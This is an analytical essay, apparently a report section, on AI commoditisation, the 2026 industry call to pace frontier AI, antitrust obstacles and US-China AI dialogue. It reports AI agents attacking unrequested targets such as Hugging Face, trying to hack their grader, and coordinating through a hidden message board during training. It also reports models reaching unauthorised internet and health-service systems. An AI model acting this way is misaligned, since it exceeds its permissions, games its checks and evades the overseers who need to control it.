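Mozilla's figures from September 2026 show how long that advantage lasts. Open and closed models could both handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Closed models also handled tasks of eight to 12 hours, a level open ones reached about 4.4 months later. The length of task that open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but trends like these seldom last.

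A lead of only four months reduces the commercial reward for being ahead but doesn't eliminate it. The reward depends on whether a company can recover the cost of a model before a free one matches it, which depends partly on how easily customers can switch. Turtel says that changing models can be as simple as editing one setting. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* is more cautious, because companies that adapt a model build up know-how that makes the next model from the same family cheaper to adopt. A free model is also useful only if someone has enough chips to run it. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, although other companies could host the model once its weights were public.

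### Military and research uses

An AI system that finds flaws in a rival's software or helps to design weapons keeps its value even if chatbots become free. Shao and Graylin accept this by limiting their public good to civilian uses. In the worked example, enmity had to fall by two thirds to keep the risk at 70 per cent. If commercial profit made up half of the winner's advantage, eliminating it would leave enmity at 0.5 and the risk at 80 per cent.

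Open weights can also reduce a military advantage, because the country that is behind can use the same models. Armed forces adopt AI so slowly that a lead of a few months may be of limited use to them. But this reassures governments only about abilities both sides already have. They race mainly for abilities their rival might get first, and no free model offers those yet.

### AI that speeds up AI research

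If AI begins to do most of the work of improving AI, the advantage of being first could grow again. In Gan's takeoff scenario, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates so sharply that the second half of the advance takes only about three of those months. A rival three months behind, roughly the lag of the best open model in December 2026, would be only halfway there when the leader finished.

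The leader would also have less reason to publish or sell its best system, since it might gain more by using it for research. Followers could then no longer distil that system, so commoditisation could stop just when the governments most needed it to continue.

Graylin doubts that such a runaway lead is possible, arguing that intelligence alone doesn't create knowledge and that even a brilliant system needs data and experiments, which take time. This objection is good for biology or weapons, where someone has to build and test physical things, but weaker for AI research, where most experiments run on computers the leader already owns. The speed of those experiments would still depend on compute, so a leader with few spare chips might not pull away as fast as Gan's scenario suggests.

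### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can withdraw a closed model or block a dangerous user, but it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. Bostrom describes a world in which some technology makes attack much easier than defence. The more people who can use such a technology, the more likely it is that at least one of them will attack. A serious attack that used a Chinese model could also increase hostility between the two governments, even if no Chinese official was involved.

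Interconnects considers the present danger small, and thinks even Anthropic's restricted Mythos model would have done relatively little harm if released openly. But it expects stronger models to be more dangerous, so it wants open models to stay several months behind closed ones to give defenders time to prepare. It thinks a ban would not work, because people can copy software anywhere and many countries can now train AI.

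This proposal would add to the rivalry, because the delay that protects the public from misuse also gives a lead to whichever country owns the closed models. If those models are American, Beijing has to trust that Washington will use the extra months only to repair software. Protecting the public would conflict less with easing the rivalry if American companies shared their warnings and fixes with Chinese ones during the delay.

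### Models that escape a chip count

Agreements that limit AI by counting chips work only if powerful systems need many chips. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers, and no inspector could track every such machine. Better training methods also weaken limits on training compute. According to Interconnects, Moonshot estimates that K3 uses its training compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. After such a gain, a limit would have to fall to 40 per cent of its old level to stop developers from building more capable models than it previously allowed.

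The source of the chips matters too. Graylin says one of China's largest food delivery companies trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Huawei chips. A count of Nvidia chips alone would not have included those chips.

Yet 50,000 chips in one cluster are hard to hide, and running a finished model takes far less hardware than training a new one. An agreement to prevent superintelligence could exempt desktop computers as long as the most advanced training still needed large data centres. The agreement would need regular revision, and it would not address the misuse of existing small models.

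### What to watch for

Cheap models are more likely to be easing the rivalry if most of the following hold:

- Outside evaluators find that companies' unreleased models are only slightly better than their public ones.
- Companies spend less on training frontier models, and governments do not make up the difference.
- Washington and Beijing relax their restrictions on chips and models as the gap between them narrows.
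- Companies go on publishing their best weights after they take the lead.
- Followers keep up even as AI does more of the research.
- Training a frontier model still takes a data centre large enough for inspectors to find.

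## The 2026 call by American AI companies to slow down

Cheap models had not eased the rivalry by late 2026, so restraint would have to come from developers or governments. Companies in one country should find restraint easier than rival governments do, because they answer to the same courts and lawmakers. In September 2026 the leaders of the four biggest American AI laboratories said they wanted to slow down. By December they had accepted considerable new oversight but had slowed development very little.

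Before the companies' call, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement dated July that asks the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier. Automated development means AI doing the research that produces better AI. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

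The statement calls for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. It says that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like laboratories to start designing the tools before the government gets involved.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more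 capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet.

That forecast is a guess, but the incident is good evidence that a leading laboratory could not properly monitor its own models. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, and that OpenAI noticed this only after the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei says milder incidents have happened at Anthropic and other companies.

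He proposes three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", who check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of other companies.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on "common safety standards as well as limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
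3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of that time. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time for alignment.

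The essay is much less conciliatory about China. Amodei wants Washington to keep the best AI chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to act against smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad. In a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he writes that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" American companies hold. If they slowed down by more than that lead, Chinese projects would overtake them.

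Amodei nevertheless accepts that slowing AI development worldwide would need China's cooperation. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, lists the agreements he has in mind, from easiest to hardest. The first would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next would have each side test models before release, and the hardest would limit how fast AI improves itself. Amodei argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage".

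The other leaders backed him within nine hours, though none of the three said how fast development should go. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote, "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded, saying, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct".

Altman did commit OpenAI to matching Anthropic's offer to evaluators, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, and to delaying its sale of shares to the public until at least 2027 because it had too much safety work to do. The delay probably matters more to a race, since a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to show fast growth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said that no laboratory could responsibly go on "scaling at maximum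 speed for much longer", according to Sloan (2026) in *Pacing consensus*. He expected voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards.

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

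### What the companies did

Sacks's test is a fair one. The table separates the steps that held something back from those that only let more people watch.

| Step | Date in 2026 | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | August | Part of its training, for two weeks |
| OpenAI delays the launch of its Astra model | September | A release, not research |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation, for 11 days |
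| Companies sign the White House Accord | 29 September | Nothing directly |
| Evaluators start work inside Anthropic | Autumn | Nothing directly |
| Anthropic adopts an internal speed limit | By early December | Possibly some AI-led research |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The pause affected reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident eight days later, so the pause and the investigation were probably connected. In September, OpenAI held back Astra to strengthen its safeguards and make sure it met a cybersecurity threshold, as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

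In the second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). When work resumed, frontier training no longer had any live internet connection. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually try to break the containment, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company must also review a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before releasing it.

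Both pauses were real restraint, but neither was pacing in Amodei's sense. OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong and resumed once it had dealt with the fault, and its rivals did not stop. A company that pauses this way will avoid repeating a known accident, but it will still reach dangerous capabilities almost as soon as it would have without pausing.

The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. None of these measures limits how fast companies may develop models. A speed limit was never likely, because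 Trump had said the day after Amodei's essay that "whoever wins AI, wins". Still, the Accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had not joined the September endorsements.

Evaluators inside the companies could make later restraint possible, though they don't slow development themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep to a common pace only if they soon learn of each other's hidden progress. Anthropic gives its evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they find. Amodei compares them with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political scientist Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish a bank severely. An evaluator at Anthropic can embarrass the company but cannot fine it or stop a training run.

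A METR report of 5 November shows the limits of voluntary openness. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, out of concern that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public and rival companies must take the most important part of the report on trust. The estimate also suggests that Anthropic had not slowed down in the weeks after the essay.

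In November Amodei turned to legislation, calling in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that a 14-day version of the speed limit already applies inside Anthropic. This internal limit comes closest to what the September essay called for, because it applies to AI improving itself, the process Amodei fears most. But Anthropic can change its own rule, and its competitors don't have to follow it.

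### Is antitrust law the obstacle?

American antitrust law restricts agreements in which competitors limit what they offer customers. If the main AI companies agreed to delay better models, customers could accuse them of this, whatever their motive. OpenAI's charter raises the same problem, because in it the company promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI and to help it instead.

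Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Six days after the essay, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Several executives praised the same essay, but that is weak evidence of an agreement because none of them promised a particular speed or date. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage anything more specific.

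Few outside the industry want to grant a broad antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose their own way to structure safety talks. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share test methods and warnings about incidents. It would help less with a joint limit on progress, because such a limit restricts what customers can buy.

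The European Union could not grant such a waiver. Constantin points out that it abolished individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004, and that its only newer guidance of this kind on standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. A US waiver might therefore leave the companies exposed to EU competition law.

Antitrust law explains why the companies have not agreed on a common speed, but it does not stop any of them from slowing down alone. Altman told reporters that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety. Congress could also set a speed limit itself, which would make an agreement between the companies unnecessary. The more basic obstacle is that each company expects to lose ground if it slows down and the others don't, as their employees said in July.

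### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

The writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, two critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small developer a larger share of its revenue than they cost Google. A limit on the rate of progress would keep a challenger behind the leader if both had to obey it. And if the largest companies had a legal forum to discuss how fast to move, they could easily use it to discuss prices.

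Anthropic has more to gain from this than most. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was winning the race when Amodei wrote. It had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares, with talk of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but observes that it was not enough to make the company delay the share sale. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, had similarly charged that an earlier Anthropic policy paper would cement the company's dominance.

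Some of what Amodei asks for does not fit this account. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. A company that only wanted to protect itself would have asked for a single weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits. The suspicion is more plausible for the antitrust waiver and the chip controls, because the waiver would let leading companies coordinate and the controls would weaken Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

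The companies' commercial motive suggests that they should not set the speed of AI development themselves, though the danger could still be real. A limit set by Congress, with penalties and no exemption for large companies that helped draft it, would answer most of the critics' objections and keep the part of the plan that might reduce the risk.

Other critics complain instead that Anthropic isn't slowing down at all. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning against it. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause even if others did not. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. The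 organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within six days. Some signatories want faster AI development, so they cannot all have the same complaint.

Amodei's second essay contains the best defence of Anthropic's conduct. He argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, because job candidates prefer employers with a good safety record and rivals then copy those employers' practices. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and he still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei himself says that this works to some extent, though less well. If so, Anthropic could give up part of its lead and lose only part of its influence, and a company whose main aim was to slow the race might accept that trade.

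### How long could American companies slow down?

The other main objection is that China would catch up. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, and Amodei accepts the principle when he says that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

Estimates of the American lead in late 2026 ranged from about three to ten months. If Chinese companies kept up their speed whatever the Americans did, a complete American stop would use up the lead in that time. A slowdown to half speed could last twice as long but would gain no more time in total. Either way, the time gained would be less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

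But Chinese companies would also slow down if much of their progress comes from learning from American models and published research. In Gan's model of a pause, about four-fifths of a follower's early progress comes from copying. The table extends this model to leads of other sizes and to a follower that copies less, and shows how many months a complete American stop could last before the follower caught up.

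| American lead | Follower copies nothing | Half its progress is copied | Four-fifths is copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 months | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 9 months | 9 | 12 | 18 |

Amodei's year is therefore possible only if the lead is at least six months and the follower depends heavily on copying. The evidence about Kimi K3 suggests that Moonshot could have built most of it without copying Claude, though the company may have learned a lot from published American research. The middle column is probably more accurate than the last, and if so, only the largest lead would allow a year.

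Under the same assumptions, a slowdown would preserve the American lead better than a pause. If American companies had a six-month lead and dropped to half speed, a follower that copied nothing would catch up after a year. One that relied on copying for four-fifths of its progress would slow down too, and would stay a little over two months behind, measured at the old speed. In this model, the leader always keeps some of its lead if it moves faster than the follower could move alone. This is a good reason to prefer a slowdown to a pause, and it would not require Chinese companies to agree to anything.

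These figures leave out two things that would shorten the time available. China's computing power is growing, which raises how fast it can advance without American help, and Chinese laboratories may soon use their own AI to do much of their research, as American ones do. The time available could also be longer than the figures suggest, because the gap between unreleased models may be wider than the gap between public ones, and stricter chip controls could slow China further.

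OpenAI's pauses barely tested any of this. Eleven days is about a sixth of the time by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models when Moonshot released its weights. Even that overstates the effect on the American lead, because Anthropic and Google kept working and the lead depends on whichever company is in front. A company that pauses alone loses ground mainly to its domestic rivals. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro three weeks after the second pause ended, but it would have trained most of the model before then, so the timing doesn't show whether Chinese companies slow down when American ones do.

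In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. Amodei warned that it "would pose grave danger", but Bauschard finds this "more asserted than demonstrated". A small advantage in models does not lead to military domination without factories, energy and allies. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant. A Chinese lead could still be dangerous, but this argument suggests that losing a month or two of the American lead would do less harm than Amodei's critics imply.

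### The reply from China

Chinese officials responded within two days, mostly to the passages about chips. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), the commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said all parties should work together and condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run newspaper Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

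The timing made a friendlier answer from Beijing less likely. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. Beijing also answered a private citizen as if he spoke for the White House, although Trump had just played down calls for his administration to slow AI development.

Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics-related AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.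 None of the three works for a company that builds China's leading models, so their comments are weak evidence of whether DeepSeek or Moonshot would slow down. Berkowitz saw no sign of a similar change of position in China.

These critics objected to the terms of the proposed slowdown, but none denied that advanced AI is dangerous. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. Amodei's plan makes that question hard to answer, because it relies on chip controls to protect the lead that lets American companies slow down, and those controls give Beijing a reason to refuse the global agreement that a longer slowdown would need.

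## Talks between Washington and Beijing

A slowdown that lasted longer than the American lead would need China's agreement. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed in writing to discuss AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither had agreed to limit what its companies build. American officials and the press have also described broader understandings, but these are weaker evidence of what Beijing accepts because they do not appear in China's own accounts.

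| Understanding | Date | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Both governments' written accounts |
| An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | September 2026 | Both governments' written accounts |
| Sharing methods for testing models before release | November 2026 | An American speech |
| Humans take part in military decisions that involve AI | November 2026 | An American television interview |
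| "Minimum guardrails" for AI safety | November 2026 | A press report |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that such talks were needed. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese government called it in-depth and professional. According to SecurityWeek, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions. No second session followed, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the first led to no joint statement, project or rules.

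*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes the failure partly to a split between political and technical delegates. It recommends that each country send senior officials together with experts, and that both leave export controls and open-source policy off the agenda. Omitting these topics would make the talks easier, but it would also exclude the subject China most wanted to raise in Geneva.

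The two countries made more progress on a much narrower subject. When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The commitment required little change from either side, since neither was known to be planning to hand that decision to a machine, and it included no means of verifying compliance. Still, the two leaders agreed on one specific point, six months after their officials' talks on a broad agenda had produced nothing.

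### From Beijing to New York

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels were.

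Trade officials then took up the subject. On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence. Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry called the session the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva talks had taken place outside that mechanism.

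The one clear advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent and He Lifeng also have tariff cuts and farm purchases to negotiate, so they have reason to keep meeting even when AI alone would not bring them together. But trade negotiators are not experts on how AI systems fail, and a collapse of the trade talks could end the AI talks too. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### The September texts compared

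Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late on the evening of 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published the Chinese account on 26 September in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both passages on AI, which are three sentences each and differ in a few words.

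| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
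| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The first difference, a small one, is that the dialogue already exists in the American text, while in the Chinese text the two sides have agreed to create it. In both texts, the two sides have only agreed to set up the incident channel. Both also refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the New York session was the first. A meeting in October would have fit "by November" but not "in November".

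The two governments' different names for the technology could cause more trouble. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. If Washington means all AI, as it now does in official documents, the two versions cover the same technology. But either government could later argue that the agreement doesn't cover an accident with an ordinary model, because researchers use "super intelligence" more narrowly.

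According to the Chinese text, the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The text does not specify which channel they would use if an AI system caused a military incident. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs in either statement. It quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship.

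The leaders differed widely on regulation. In the Oval Office on 24 September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump as intending to "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, and Greer as saying the summit brought "no specific new AI developments". Greer's remark is consistent with the published texts if the negotiators had already settled the dialogue and the channel in New York. That seems likely, because Bessent had concentrated on the channel there.

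### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He warned that Americans should have no illusions about the differences between the countries. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he presented the dialogue alongside new boards for trade and investment.

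The closest Chinese equivalent came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China-US AI dialogue in November discuss?") cites people involved in China's negotiations, who said the two countries had left specific questions for November because time was very short in September. The article suggests three: how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report and how, and how to bring more countries into the discussion. Bessent's agenda also includes incident reports. Unlike the Chinese one, it includes tests before release but no role for other countries.

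Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The Chinese account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue or any progress on the incident channel.

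There appears to be no public report that the promised exchange took place. Two days before the summit, the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Officials may have met in private, or counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange, since Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If the exchange was only delayed, that is a minor failure so far, but the Geneva talks also ended without an announcement. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

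### Two reported agreements from Shenzhen

On the day of the meeting, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. The Chinese account mentions no such agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's version. BigGo's report may be a loose description of Xi's appeal for coordination. Without a published text, nobody can tell what the guardrails would require, so the report doesn't show that either country has accepted any.

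Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Xi's published words about human control are compatible with Bessent's account but do not mention armed forces.

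If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes much further than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also much vaguer. For example, warships already carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a person would react too slowly. A ban on autonomy in "major" actions might allow such guns, but a rule that humans take part in every decision would not. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

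Even a precise version would not affect the race to superintelligence, because it would restrict how armed forces use AI, not how capable AI becomes. But it could lower the risk of an accidental war.

### What a hotline can do

Commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened that August. The link was popularly known as the red telephone, but it carried written messages by teleprinter so that neither side had to rely on a hurried spoken translation.

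The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were only going to investigate. Soviet ships were nearby, and their commanders might otherwise have mistaken the flight for the start of an American intervention.

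AI could cause similar confusion. If the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American servers. A quick message explaining that a test had gone wrong and how to block the agents might have prevented retaliation and limited the damage.

A Chinese blogger, Wang Zhiyuan (2026), links the channel to an incident that CNN reported two days before the New York talks. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship. The resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has said that the incident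 led to the agreement. The timing suggests a link but is weak evidence for one, because the leaders had already agreed in May to talk about AI.

A hotline might not have helped with that ship. The Americans did not know that their report was false, so they had no AI incident to announce. China could have used a hotline to explain what the ship was carrying, but only if it had known about the operation. A person checking the machine's work stopped the boarding. A hotline is more useful once someone has recognised the error, or when the other side can already see an accident.

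### When nobody answers

A hotline also works only if both sides answer it, and China has often refused to talk to the American military when relations were bad. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two defence ministries agreed on a direct telephone link in 2008. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. The Chinese ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

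Beijing seems to treat such contacts partly as a reward for good relations. It may also fear that a reliable hotline would make American forces more willing to operate near its coast. Both reasons are weaker when the subject is a runaway AI system. Such a system could damage Chinese networks while officials waited for relations to improve, so China has more to lose from ignoring a warning about AI than from ignoring a complaint about a balloon.

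Some calls have worked. In October 2020 the top American general, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that no American attack was coming, because intelligence suggested that China feared one. The two men already knew each other, which made the reassurance easier to believe.

Washington and Beijing may need regular meetings as well as a hotline. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum based partly on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. They find that such forums last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in the talks. Political disputes can still interrupt them. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until April 2024.

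### What the two sides have not defined

The 1963 memorandum created the link, but it took years to build a fuller warning system around it. In 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of certain events, such as an accidental launch or an unexplained object on a missile warning system. In 1987 they agreed to open permanent centres to exchange notices. The American–Chinese AI channel is still at an earlier stage than the 1963 link, because the published texts leave all of these questions open:

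- Which incidents should a government report? OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, with no evidence that it saw patients' records. One government might report such an event and the other might regard it as routine.
- Who decides whether an incident is serious? According to Wang, China does not want the United States to set the threshold alone.
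- Who staffs the channel, and do they have enough technical knowledge to judge a warning at night or in a crisis?
- How soon must a government send a warning, and what must it contain?
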